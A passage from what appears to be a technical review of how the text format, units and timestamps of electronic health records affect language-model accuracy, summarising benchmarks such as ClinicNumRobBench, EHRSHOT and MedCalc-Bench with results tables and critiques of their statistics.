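- Comparison: when did a vital sign first exceed a threshold, or when was it highest?
- Counting: in how many records did the patient have, for example, a fast heart rate?

A program computes the correct answers from the original data. The researchers tested 17 models, of which GPT-5 was one of the strongest. Its accuracy was:

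| Question type | JSON-like | Fixed sentences | Note style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 100% | 100% | 98.75% |
| Arithmetic | 97.3% | 98.0% | 93.5% |
| Comparison | 86.7% | 84.8% | 72.2% |
| Counting | 78.6% | 79.6% | 62.2% |

Switching from JSON-like text to fixed sentences changed GPT-5's accuracy by less than 2 points on every question type. Switching to notes made a large difference, mainly on comparison and counting questions. GPT-5 got only 3 of the 240 lookup questions wrong with notes. On the 201 counting questions, its correct answers fell from 158 with JSON-like text to 125 with notes.

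The other models mostly followed the same pattern. The note style lowered lookup accuracy for all 17 models and counting accuracy for 16, compared with JSON-like text. Counting accuracy changed by less than 2 points between JSON-like text and fixed sentences for 10 models. Llama-3.1-8B changed the most, scoring 15.9% with JSON-like text, 29.9% with fixed sentences and 20.9% with notes.

According to the paper, models with extra medical training tended to lose less accuracy when the format changed. This may only reflect low starting scores. MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, had little accuracy to lose on counting, where its score went from 15.9% to 15.4%.

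GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, scored higher than GPT-5 with JSON-like text on both comparison (95.3%) and counting (82.6%). Answers had to match exactly after a light cleanup, so some of GPT-5's errors may have been in how it wrote its answers.

#### Why counting suffers more than lookup

A lookup question depends on one record, while a count depends on all of them. If a model misjudges 2% of records independently, it answers 98% of lookups correctly but judges every record in a set of 20 correctly only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). A format that makes each record slightly harder to read can therefore have almost no effect on lookup and a large effect on counting.

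Some of the counting questions also require a calculation for every record. Examples are how often the mean arterial pressure was above 100 mmHg and how often the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) was above 0.7. Comparison questions also require the whole history, because the model can't identify the highest temperature without checking every reading.

#### Whether the three texts had the same content

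The paper describes the three versions as semantically equivalent. That is fair for the JSON-like text and the fixed sentences, which contain the same measurements in the same order. But the note-style texts were longer, averaging 1,480 tokens, compared with 745 for the JSON-like text and 551 for the fixed sentences. Many also used abbreviations, and some lacked units, which the researchers also tested separately.

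Some of the note-style texts also contained wrong values. The researchers checked 100 by hand and found 96 correct. They concluded that these errors were unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy, which is reasonable for lookup but less certain for counting. If 4% of single records were wrong, about a third of ten-record histories would contain at least one error (1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 0.34). Most of these errors wouldn't change the count, because the wrong value would have to be on the other side of the threshold from the correct one. The errors could still account for part of GPT-5's 16-point drop.

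The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the benchmark, giving a total of 1,624 questions when the rows of its table add up to 1,424. GPT-5's percentages match the row counts (158 of 201 is 78.6%), so the mistake is probably in the total, and it doesn't affect the accuracy figures.

### Whole patient records in five formats

Hegselmann and colleagues tested formats on a harder problem, predicting what would happen to real patients. They used EHRSHOT, a public benchmark with the records of 6,739 adults treated at Stanford between 1990 and 2023. The records contain 41.7 million events. EHRSHOT defines 15 prediction tasks in four groups:

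- three on hospital operations: a stay of more than seven days, readmission within 30 days, and transfer to intensive care
- five on whether a coming laboratory result will be abnormal, such as high potassium or low sodium
- six on new diagnoses, such as lupus or pancreatic cancer
- one on the findings of a chest X-ray

The benchmark fixes which patients are for training and which are for testing. For each prediction, the researchers wrote out the events that came before it. The language model Qwen3-Embedding-8B computed an embedding of the text, and a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, predicted the outcome from it. The AUROC scores were:

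| Format | Hospital operations | Laboratory results | New diagnoses | Chest X-ray | Average of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 0.797 | 0.842 | 0.714 | 0.722 | 0.769 |
| Markdown | 0.773 | 0.859 | 0.725 | 0.694 | 0.763 |
| JSON | 0.773 | 0.858 | 0.736 | 0.690 | 0.764 |
| XML | 0.771 | 0.862 | 0.726 | 0.676 | 0.759 |
| YAML | 0.773 | 0.863 | 0.723 | 0.684 | 0.761 |

The plain list has the highest average, but the differences are small, and its 95% confidence interval (0.744 to 0.794) includes the averages of all the other formats. This is a weak test, because the same patients appear in every format and a patient-by-patient comparison could detect smaller effects.

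The list's overall average also combines worse scores than the other formats for laboratory results and new diagnoses with better scores for hospital operations and chest X-rays. Because the overall score is an average of groups, the single X-ray task counts as much as the six diagnosis tasks together. If each of the 15 tasks counted equally, the list would rank last instead of first, averaging about 0.774 compared with 0.777 to 0.781 for the other formats. These results therefore don't establish that any of the five formats is best.

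#### Whether the five texts had the same content

The Markdown version differed from the list in content as well as layout. It included visit dates, in addition to the extra values and the labels such as "low" mentioned earlier. These additions may explain why it did better on laboratory results. A hemoglobin value labeled "low" is an obvious clue for a model predicting anemia.

The researchers used standard software to convert the Markdown version to JSON, XML and YAML, so all four started with the same content. Their average scores differ by only 0.005. Even this comparison isn't exact, because the formats fit different amounts of patient data into the 8,192 tokens, which Hegselmann and colleagues suggest is why XML scored slightly lower. But the missing text may not have mattered much, because Qwen3-Embedding-8B did best on the plain list when they cut the list to 4,096 tokens.

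Changing which facts the list contained had a much larger effect than changing the format. Keeping the first entry for each code instead of the latest lowered the average from 0.769 to 0.721, a drop almost ten times the difference between the four formats with matching content. Adding dates to the list changed its average by only 0.004.

The two other embedding models of similar size performed worse with the plain list, averaging 0.737 and 0.725. Their performance dropped when the list was long, and they often did better with shorter or more structured text such as Markdown. The finding that a plain list is good enough therefore applies to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, not to embedding models in general.

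### Why the studies disagree

Pator found a difference of 0.19 between two formats, while Hegselmann and colleagues found almost none. The choice of model explains part of this discrepancy. The medication study and ClinicNumRobBench both tested Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. In both, the 8-billion-parameter model did better with sentences than with JSON, by 0.03 in F1 on medication lists and by 14 percentage points on counting. The 70-billion-parameter model's scores differed between the two formats by about 0.01 in F1 and 1.5 percentage points.

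Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, however. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are almost the same size, but Mistral gained six times as much from the narrative. Llama-3.1-8B is about a year newer, so better training may matter as much as more parameters. The larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5, read JSON as easily as sentences, but the note style, with its long texts and varied wording, still lowered their counting scores by 12 and 16 points.

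How much a missed entry matters depends on the task, as it does with counting and lookup. Listing every active drug is like counting, because one missed entry makes the answer incomplete. A missed entry matters less when predicting an outcome. When Hegselmann and colleagues removed all medications, all diagnoses or all procedures from the text, the average score changed little, because the rest of the record contained much of the same information. A model that misreads one line can still rank the patient correctly, and AUROC measures only ranking. The other two medical studies required exact answers.

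Training on labeled examples can also cancel out the effect of format. Hegselmann and colleagues trained a new classifier for each format, so it could adjust to any consistent effect of the punctuation or layout. This fits the earlier result from *TabLLM*, where eight examples were enough to remove the advantage of prose over a list. Pator's models and those in ClinicNumRobBench answered without examples. A hospital that asks a chatbot about a patient usually gives it no examples either, so these two studies are a better guide to how much format could matter there.

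None of the three medical studies tested a model stronger than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The newest models may read long, irregular notes much better, but a high score on lookup questions wouldn't be enough to show that improvement, because GPT-5 already answered almost all of those questions correctly.

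## Experiments on units and numbers

### How a number loses its unit

A database often keeps a number and its unit in different places. The unit may be part of a column name, such as "weight_kg", and a serializer that replaces column names with plainer labels will remove it. It may appear only in a data dictionary, the document that explains what each column contains. In FHIR the unit has its own field, so a program that copies only the value drops it. Some hospital databases don't record the unit because everyone at the hospital uses the same one.

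The customary unit may differ between hospitals, because laboratories report in either conventional units, such as mg/dL, or SI units, such as mmol/L. The international federation for clinical chemistry recommended SI units in 1966, according to *National recommendations of the Croatian society of medical biochemistry and laboratory medicine*, but hospitals in the United States still commonly report glucose in mg/dL.

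### When a wrong unit gives a believable answer

A blood glucose of 25 is dangerously low in mg/dL and dangerously high in mmol/L. At 25 mg/dL, or about 1.4 mmol/L, a patient can have seizures or lose consciousness and needs sugar at once. A reading of 25 mmol/L is about 450 mg/dL, using the conversion in *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* (mmol/L = mg/dL × 0.05551). A patient with that reading may need insulin, which could kill a patient at 25 mg/dL.

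The second example is a kidney calculation. The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood. Doctors use it to set doses of drugs that leave the body through the kidneys. For a man,

clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL).

A hypothetical 70-year-old man weighs 70 kg, or 154 pounds, and has a creatinine of 134 µmol/L. Dividing by 88.4 converts the creatinine to 1.52 mg/dL, so his creatinine clearance is (70 × 70)/(72 × 1.52), or about 45 mL/min, which is well below normal.

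If a model leaves the creatinine in µmol/L, the result is 0.5. That would mean almost no kidney function, and a doctor would probably notice the mistake. If the model instead reads 154 pounds as 154 kg, the result is 99, which looks normal. The man could then get the full dose of a drug when he should get a reduced one.

Some versions of the formula use an adjusted weight for obese patients, which would reduce the error. If the man is 175 cm tall, the usual adjustment turns 154 kg into 104 kg and gives a clearance of 67, still about 50% too high.

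Whether a mistake is visible depends on the size of the conversion factor and on how much the measurement varies between patients.

| Measurement | Units | Factor | Effect of confusing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | mmol/L, mEq/L | 1 | None, because the numbers are the same |
| Body weight | kg, pounds | 2.2 | Often believable |
| Bilirubin | mg/dL, µmol/L | 17.1 | A normal 17 µmol/L can look like severe jaundice |
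| Glucose | mg/dL, mmol/L | 18 | A dangerous high can look like a dangerous low |
| Creatinine | mg/dL, µmol/L | 88.4 | Usually an impossible value |

A program that rejects impossible values would therefore catch the creatinine error but not the other harmful ones.

### Whether models ask for a missing unit

In *Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models*, Hussain and Grundy (2025) asked several OpenAI models, "My blood sugar is 25, what should I do?" None of the models checked the unit before answering. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 assumed mg/dL, and GPT-4 described life-threatening low blood sugar. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini assumed mmol/L and described dangerously high blood sugar.

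The newer models' guess was probably better, since a person with a glucose of 25 mg/dL would often be too confused to type a question. A number in a database comes with no such hint about its unit. All of these models are now old, and they were tested on a single question.

Normal ranges might help a model guess a unit, but older models were unreliable on these too. *ChatGPT and reference intervals* reports that the units varied substantially when GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave normal ranges for laboratory tests.

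More recent evidence comes mostly from outside medicine. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognize an ambiguous question but rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer it. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) describes how models tend to assume the most common reading, such as the US meaning of a term when the user intended the UK one. Such a model might assume that a glucose value with no unit is in mg/dL, even if the patient lives in a country that uses mmol/L.

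Unclear units may be one of the easier gaps for models to notice. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) gives models programming tasks with unclear requirements. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o asked the right question about unclear units in 66.7% of cases. No model asked the right question in more than 16.7% of cases where it was unclear how to treat a collection of items.

A scoring rule in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) deducts points if a model accepts an implausible value, or if it corrects the value or its unit without saying so. A model that silently reads a creatinine of "134 mg/dL" as 134 µmol/L would lose points even though it is probably right. The penalty makes sense because a doctor can't check a correction that the answer doesn't mention.

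### Removing units from vital signs

One experiment in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* isolates the effect of units. The researchers took the fixed-sentence version of the ClinicNumRobBench vital signs and changed its wording in five ways. They removed the units, abbreviated the names of the measurements (such as "HR" for heart rate), did both, shuffled the order of the measurements, or changed separators such as commas and colons. Fourteen models then answered the 201 counting questions. Their accuracy was:

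| Version of the text | Average of 14 models | GPT-4.1-mini | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4% | 82.1% | 59.7% |
| Order shuffled | 45.8% | 81.9% | 57.7% |
| Units removed | 45.1% | 81.8% | 57.7% |
| Separators changed | 44.6% | 81.1% | 53.7% |
| Names abbreviated | 43.0% | 80.8% | 53.5% |
| Names abbreviated and units removed | 41.6% | 79.2% | 44.8% |

The paper concludes that abbreviations and missing units are the main causes of errors, and that order and separators have a negligible effect. The averages support this for abbreviations but not for units. Removing units lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, or about three questions out of 201, while changing separators lowered it by 1.8 points.

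Models lost an average of 4.8 points when records had abbreviations and no units, which equals the sum of the losses from each change alone. This average doesn't support the paper's suggestion that losing several clues together does additional harm. Phi-3.5-mini's results do fit it, with losses of 2 points without units, 6 with abbreviations, and 15 with both.

Removing units had a small effect, but it didn't make the text ambiguous, so units may still be important in other cases. The counting questions concern heart rate and blood pressure, which hospitals almost everywhere record in beats per minute and mmHg, so a heart rate of 110 is clear without its unit. *TrustDABench* (2026), a data analysis benchmark, has a stricter rule that ignoring a planted unit conversion must change the final answer. Removing "mg/dL" from a glucose result could meet that standard, unlike removing "mmHg" from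 a blood pressure reading.

### Comparing values in different units

Even when the text includes the units, a model may use them badly. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. They measured how close each pair was by the margin

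log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂,

where r is the number, s is the size of its unit, and the logarithms are to base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is −0.04. The negative sign means that the second quantity is larger, and a margin near zero means that the two are almost equal.

The models were accurate when the margin was large but much less accurate when it was near zero. They also tended to do worse when a pair mixed metric and imperial units.

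Sasaki and colleagues then tested how the models made their choices by fitting simple statistical models that predicted a language model's preference from different clues. If a language model converted both quantities to one unit before comparing them, the margin between them should predict its preference well. For Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths, the margin explained 69% of the variation in preference across all pairs, but only 2% among close pairs, where one quantity was less than about 1.6 times the other. Two cruder clues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 82% across all pairs and 76% among close ones. When comparing 110 centimeters with 1.2 meters, for example, the model seems to have weighed the larger number against the larger unit without doing the conversion.

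Doctors often compare close values, because they want to know whether a result has changed. Suppose one hospital measures a patient's creatinine as 134 µmol/L and another later measures it as 1.6 mg/dL, which is 141 µmol/L. The size of the margin is only 0.02, and the lower concentration has the larger number.

Sasaki and colleagues tested only lengths and masses, and they asked the models to name the larger quantity directly. A stronger model that writes out the conversion would probably do better. A serializer can avoid the problem by converting all of a patient's creatinine results to one unit, if it knows the original units.

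### Unit errors in medical calculations

Converting units adds a step to a calculation, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. When ClinicNumRobBench presented vital signs in the style of doctors' notes, GPT-4.1-mini answered 96.5% of one-step arithmetic questions correctly, 92.5% of two-step questions and 88.5% of three-step questions. With JSON-like text, five of the six medically trained models scored lower on arithmetic than the general models they came from.

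Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, counted the types of error in longer calculations. They used MedCalc-Bench, which pairs patient notes with questions that require one of 55 medical calculators. After removing faulty cases, they had 940 left. The benchmark had a unit error in one heart-rhythm calculation, where the question asked for seconds but the answer key was in milliseconds.

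Another language model then labeled the errors in each answer, and one answer could have several labels. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned step by step, its answers received 2,460 error labels, of which 204 (8%) were for unit conversion. If no answer received the same label twice, more than a fifth of all the answers had a unit conversion error.

The 8% figure is uncertain and may be too low. Using 134 µmol/L as 134 mg/dL in a formula counts as a unit conversion error, but a separate label for extracting the wrong value from a note also includes treating µmol/L as mg/dL. A judge could reasonably give the same mistake either label. Wang and colleagues compared the judge's labels with those of medical experts on 46 questions. Agreement ranged from 73% to 90% for the six types of error they report, which don't include unit conversion.

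The study also tested two remedies. One had the model write Python code for the calculation, and the other looked up the correct formula and added it to the prompt.

| Method | Unit conversion errors | Arithmetic errors | Formula errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 204 | 426 | 757 |
| Code only | 181 | 91 | 776 |
| Formula lookup only | 107 | 318 | 211 |
| Code and formula lookup | 83 | 74 | 170 |

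Having the model write code removed most of the arithmetic errors but few of the unit errors. A program will correctly divide 134 by 88.4 to convert a unit, but only if the model includes that step. Looking up the formula reduced unit errors more than code did, probably because the formula lists the unit each input needs.

Unit errors may also be harder for a model to catch than arithmetic errors. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that arithmetic mistakes inserted into a partly worked solution often led models to check the work, while unit mistakes frequently carried through to the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did correct a unit mistake that gave 10,800 seconds where the problem needed 180 minutes. The paper advises caution about its unit results because many of the questions didn't specify a unit for the answer.

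### Letting code do the calculation

Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, tested code more closely, using 1,100 cases from a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench, with 20 cases for each of the 55 calculators. They compared three approaches:

- The model did the arithmetic itself.
- The model wrote a short Python program for each case, and a computer ran it.
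- A library of hand-written calculators did the calculation. It covered 22 of the 55 calculators and abstained, meaning that it gave no answer, on the rest.

For the first two approaches, the researchers gave the model the patient's note, the formula and the correct input values. They tested the library both with the correct values and with values the model extracted from the note. The models were the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

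| Approach | 7B: right | 7B: wrong | 7B: no answer | 32B: right | 32B: wrong | 32B: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model does the arithmetic | 72.0% | 28.0% | 0% | 83.5% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Model writes a program | 75.3% | 18.0% | 6.7% | 90.5% | 8.8% | 0.7% |
| Library, correct values given | 40.0% | 0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Library, model extracts values | 38.8% | 0.6% | 60.6% | 39.0% | 0.2% | 60.8% |

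Writing a program raised the larger model's accuracy by 7.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 14.6. The smaller model's gain of 3.3 points could be due to chance. Another small model, Mistral-7B, was less accurate when it wrote programs (31.4%) than when it did the arithmetic itself (39.1%). Current models write much better code than these models do, so the size of the benefit has probably changed.

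#### Conversions that nobody needed

One of the researchers read a sample of 60 failures from each Qwen model to find out why the programs still gave wrong answers. Of these, 46 of the smaller model's failures and 32 of the larger model's fell under "wrong variables or units". The count doesn't separate units from other wrong inputs, but Ocampo Osorio and colleagues write that one of the two main remaining problems was invented unit conversions, in which the model converted a correct value that was already in the right unit.

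An error like this can produce a believable result. Suppose a program receives the 70-year-old man's correct weight of 70 kg and converts it as if it were in pounds. It then uses a weight of 32 kg and returns a clearance of 20 mL/min, which suggests severe kidney disease. The program runs without an error message, and its arithmetic is correct.

A hand-written calculator runs the same code for every patient, so it can't add a made-up unit conversion in a particular case. With correct inputs, the calculator library was right in all 440 cases it covered. In the same cases, programs written by the larger model were right 98.6% of the time, and those written by the smaller model were right 84.2% of the time.

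#### Whether to answer when the library abstains

The library gave no answer in the other 660 cases. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend using verified calculators where they exist, having the model write programs elsewhere, and giving no answer where neither is reliable. With the larger model, using the library first and programs for everything else gave 91.1% accuracy overall.

In the 660 cases that the library didn't cover, the larger model's programs were right 85.1% of the time and wrong 14.6%, so using them adds about 562 right answers and 96 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about six times the benefit of a right one. For drug doses, a hospital might prefer to have no answer and let a pharmacist do the calculation.

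The library's perfect score also depends on each value being in the required unit. When the larger model extracted the values from the notes, the library was still right in 97.5% of the cases it covered. But the benchmark follows US conventions, and Ocampo Osorio and colleagues point out that they didn't test notes with laboratory values in mmol/L, where unit errors could be more common.

#### A unit that never reached the text

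A calculator cannot recover a unit that the serializer dropped. If the text says only "Weight: 154", someone or something has to choose pounds or kilograms before the calculation starts. If the model uses kilograms when the weight was in pounds, even a verified calculator will return a clearance of 99. A hospital could require its calculators to reject any number without a unit, so that a missing unit produces no answer instead of a wrong one. The hospital would still have to change the serializer to print the unit.

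A unit error can also occur before the data reaches the serializer, and a serializer that copies the number and unit exactly will copy the error too. *24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women* is a case report about a unit conversion failure in a hospital laboratory. Staff took a week to recognize that a pregnant woman's urine protein result might be wrong. Comparing the laboratory's computer system with the hospital's didn't reveal the error because both showed the same result.

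## Experiments on dates, times and order

### What a timestamp carries

Two patients can have the same events in the same order and still have different illnesses. Suppose a patient's creatinine rises from 134 to 168 µmol/L. If this happens within 48 hours, it counts as acute kidney injury, because the threshold is a rise of 26.5 µmol/L in that time. If it takes two years, it suggests slow, chronic disease. Text without dates can preserve the order of the two results, but it loses the time between them.

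A timestamp also gives the time of day, which matters for tests such as glucose, because a sample taken before breakfast usually has less sugar than one taken after. The calendar date connects the patient to outside events. A fever and cough in New York in April 2020 probably meant something different from the same symptoms in April 2015. Times also link entries in different tables. A database may store drug doses in one table and blood tests in another, and often only the times show whether a sample came before or after a dose.

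Order can also mislead, because text has to list simultaneous events one after another. *The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling* (2026), a review of models that treat records as streams of events, warns that this can lead a model to infer causal links that don't exist. If a doctor orders a blood test and a drug at the same time, the text might list the drug first, and a model could wrongly infer that the doctor ordered the test to check the drug's effects.

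### When staff took, reported and entered a result

Like FHIR, MIMIC-IV has separate times for a laboratory sample ("charttime") and its result ("storetime"). According to *labevents*, MIMIC's documentation for the laboratory table, the laboratory returns a result within 4 to 12 hours. HL7's *Observation AnalysisDateTime* adds an optional third time to FHIR, for when an instrument analyzed the sample.

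Observations that staff enter by hand may carry an estimated or default time. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a practical guide, gives the example of a nurse who records a wound care observation at 10:13 and estimates its time as 8:20. In another example, a nurse finishes a task at 09:12 and enters it at 11:31, but the software fills in a default time of 08:00. Some timestamps are also less exact than they look. According to MIMIC's documentation, a measurement from 04:23 may appear under 04:00 because staff chart by the hour, and columns that hold only a date show midnight.

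Merging these times can give a model a result before the doctor could have seen it. Suppose a hospital tests whether a model would have stopped the 67-year-old woman's spironolactone at 10:00 on March 2. Her record now includes a blood pressure reading and the time each entry reached the database.

| Entry | Time of the event | Time it reached the database | In the database at 10:00 on March 2? |
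|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine 168 µmol/L | February 27, 07:45 | February 27, 12:30 | Yes |
| Potassium 5.9 mmol/L | March 2, 08:10 | March 2, 13:40 | No |
| Blood pressure 104/62 mmHg | March 2, 08:20 | March 2, 10:13 | No |

If the hospital's program selects every entry with an event time before 10:00, the prompt contains all three. Given the high potassium result, the model stops the drug, which looks like a better decision than the doctor's. But the doctor didn't have the potassium result, and a model in live use wouldn't have had it either, so the test overstates how well the model would perform.

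*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) calls this availability leakage and recommends freezing the information visible at the time of the query. In the blood pressure example, this excludes a reading that the nurse had from 08:20, but it is still the right rule for testing a model that reads only the database.

Diagnosis codes can leak even more. Hospitals finalize them after discharge, so a code in the record of a stay may describe how the stay ended. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* gives the example of a model that predicts in-hospital death from data that includes a code for brain death.

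Some recent benchmarks guard against leaking later information to the model. *ClinSeekAgent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets its agent query only what was available before the prediction time and hides all diagnosis codes from the current stay. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replays hospital stays in one-day steps and releases each event once clinicians could have known about it. When the timing is uncertain, it uses the latest plausible day, so that mistakes withhold information instead of leaking it. However, each day's results come before that day's decisions, so an evening result could still reach the model before a decision that doctors made that morning.

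### Dates and clock times with two readings

The date 02/03/2026 means March 2 in Britain and February 3 in the United States. Suppose a British hospital prints the woman's potassium under 02/03/2026 and her creatinine under 27/02/2026. A reader who takes the potassium date as American would place that test 24 days before the creatinine instead of three days after it. The creatinine date is a clue that the day comes first, because there is no 27th month, but a text with only one date might offer no clue.

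Day-first and month-first dates can be confused on 132 days of the year, when the day number is 12 or less and differs from the month number. A program that rejects impossible values wouldn't catch the mistake, since both readings are real dates. The usual way to avoid the ambiguity is to write the year first, as in 2026-03-02.

Time zones can cause similar errors. Te Whatu Ora, New Zealand's health agency, requires observation times on its server to be in UTC, the international reference time, according to its *Shared Care FHIR API*. In early March, New Zealand is 13 hours ahead of UTC, so if a blood sample were taken at 08:10 on March 2, the database would store the sample's time as 19:10 on March 1. If the serializer printed that time without the zone, a morning sample would look like an evening one. If the drug table used local time, a dose given at 21:00 on March 1 would seem to follow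 the sample, although the patient took it 11 hours earlier.

The same error can cause leakage. A program that compares UTC times with a local cutoff of 10:00 would include results from as late as 23:00 that night. In New York in winter, the error would instead exclude results from the last five hours before the cutoff.

### Removing and shuffling times

The most direct test of whether models use timestamps comes from outside medicine. In *Put the World Back*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) took 310 four-option multiple-choice questions from an existing benchmark and changed only the times. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

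For 150 of the questions, the model received a list of plays from a professional basketball game with one play missing. It also received a table of the score and each team's chance of winning over time, with the missing play's row marked. It had to choose the missing play.

The other 160 questions used news events from the GDELT database. Each question included six to eight news summaries, a series of scores from −10 (conflict) to +10 (cooperation), and a list of the event times in random order, not matched to the summaries. The model had to choose the true order of the events.

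The researchers asked every question in four conditions:

- Full: the original times.
- Relative: seconds before or after the missing play, or hours since the first row of the news series. This keeps the order and spacing but removes the game clock or calendar date.
- Removed: no times at all.
- Shuffled: real times attached to the wrong events.

The models' accuracy was:

| Task and model | Full | Relative | Removed | Shuffled |
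|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.0% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 88.7% |
| Basketball, GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.3% | 98.7% | 94.7% | 86.7% |
| Basketball, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 91.3% | 94.0% | 86.0% | 84.0% |
| Basketball, Qwen3.5-9B | 68.0% | 68.0% | 51.3% | 59.3% |
| News, Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.6% | 55.0% | 43.1% | 59.4% |
| News, GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.9% | 40.0% | 12.5% | 31.9% |
| News, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 29.4% | 23.8% | 28.8% | 25.0% |

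#### Why high accuracy did not show that models used the times

When every clock time was removed from the basketball questions, Claude Sonnet 5 answered only five fewer of the 150 questions correctly. The marked row gave the model information it would otherwise have needed the times to work out. If the score changes from 75–75 to 75–78 in that row, the missing play was a three-pointer by the second team, regardless of the time.

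Huang and colleagues had another language model read GLM-5.3-Flash's reasoning and label the step that decided each answer. In 61% to 66% of runs, depending on the condition, that step was reading the change in score. In another 21% to 25%, it was general basketball knowledge, such as which players were on the court. With the original times, the model used the time between two plays to keep or reject an option in only 2% of runs. With shuffled times, the model detected in only 1% of runs that the plays and the table no longer matched.

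Shuffling the times lowered accuracy more than removing them did for three of the four models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to plays no longer matching the scores. But they also sorted the plays by their new, wrong times, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wrong times from that of wrong order. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, was the exception. It lost 17 points without times and 9 with shuffled times, so it may have relied on times more than the others did.

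#### When order was not available

The news questions gave no order to copy, and GLM-5.3-Flash's accuracy fell from 52% to 12.5% without times. The score was below chance because many runs reached their length limit without choosing an answer, which counted as wrong. In 42% of the labeled runs, the model's output favored no option at any point. If the model had picked at random in those cases, its accuracy would have been roughly 23%, close to chance. The times therefore raised this model's accuracy by nearly 30 points, less than the raw difference of about 40.

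Much of that benefit came from memory. The models were instructed to use only the information in the prompt, but in 46% of runs with full dates, GLM-5.3-Flash's answer depended on recalling when a story happened and matching it to a listed date. For example, it recalled that Britain and Australia announced a trade deal on June 15, 2021. With relative times, the share fell to 16%, and the model more often matched a story's tone to the conflict scores, which gave the right answer only 41% of the time.

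Claude Sonnet 5 still scored 43% without any times, which Huang and colleagues also attribute to memory. Wrong dates lowered its score by only 6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A model can't remember a private patient's medical history in this way, so the loss from replacing dates with relative times could be smaller in health records.

Earlier models also relied on dates to recall facts. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4, on 3,000 factual questions that ended with a year. Replacing the year with a phrase such as "5 years ago" made the models miss 28% to 50% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, although they could work out which year the phrase meant. Removing the year made them miss 40% to 49%, so more than half of the correct answers didn't depend on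 it.

#### Whether models noticed wrong times

GLM-5.3-Flash reported a problem in 36% of the news runs with shuffled times and 11% of those with correct times, so some of the 36% were probably false alarms. These figures are uncertain because a second labeling model agreed with the first on 30 of 36 sample runs, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. A model's written reasoning may also differ from how it reached its answer. The accuracy scores don't depend on the labels and are stronger evidence.

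### Dates and recency in patient records

Hegselmann and colleagues got worse results on the Stanford prediction tasks when they used the first entry for each code instead of the latest. Adding dates to the latest entries changed little. They also added dates to the first entries. The table gives the AUROC for three of the four task groups, and the average across all four with its 95% confidence interval.

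| Entries kept | Dates | Laboratory results | New diagnoses | Chest X-ray | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | No | 0.842 | 0.714 | 0.722 | 0.769 (0.744–0.794) |
| Latest | Yes | 0.844 | 0.692 | 0.727 | 0.765 (0.734–0.795) |
| First | No | 0.715 | 0.731 | 0.676 | 0.721 (0.694–0.747) |
| First | Yes | 0.703 | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.703 (0.675–0.730) |

Keeping the first entries harmed predictions of laboratory results the most, probably because a potassium result from last week predicts the next one better than a result from ten years ago. It did not harm predictions of new diagnoses, for which an old entry may be as useful as a recent one.

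When dates were added to the first entries, the average fell from 0.721 to 0.703, though the intervals overlap. Dates should have helped most with these entries, because they would have shown which values were years out of date. Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that current embedding models don't use explicit dates in a long list effectively. The dates also took up space within the token limit, but this probably wasn't the main cause of the drop, since shortening the undated list did no harm.

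Recency therefore had a large effect because the serializer selected the right values, and the model could benefit without looking at the dates. The result also applies only to embedding models. A model that writes out its answer can look up a particular date in the record, as GPT-5 did on the ClinicNumRobBench lookup questions.

### Clock times and intervals in laboratory predictions

Im, Oh and Choi (2025), in *LabTOP*, found a much larger effect of time. They trained a model on intensive care records to predict the value of a patient's next laboratory test from earlier events, such as tests and drugs. Before each event, the text had four time markers: days since admission to intensive care, day of the week, hour, and minute in blocks of ten. For example, an event at 13:38 on the first day, a Tuesday, became day 1, Tuesday, 13h, 30m.

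For comparison, they trained a version that received the number of minutes between consecutive events instead. They measured error in two ways. The normalized error divides the average error for each test by the range between its 1st and 99th percentiles, so that tests in different units are comparable. The percentage error divides each error by the average of the predicted and true values. The results on MIMIC-IV were:

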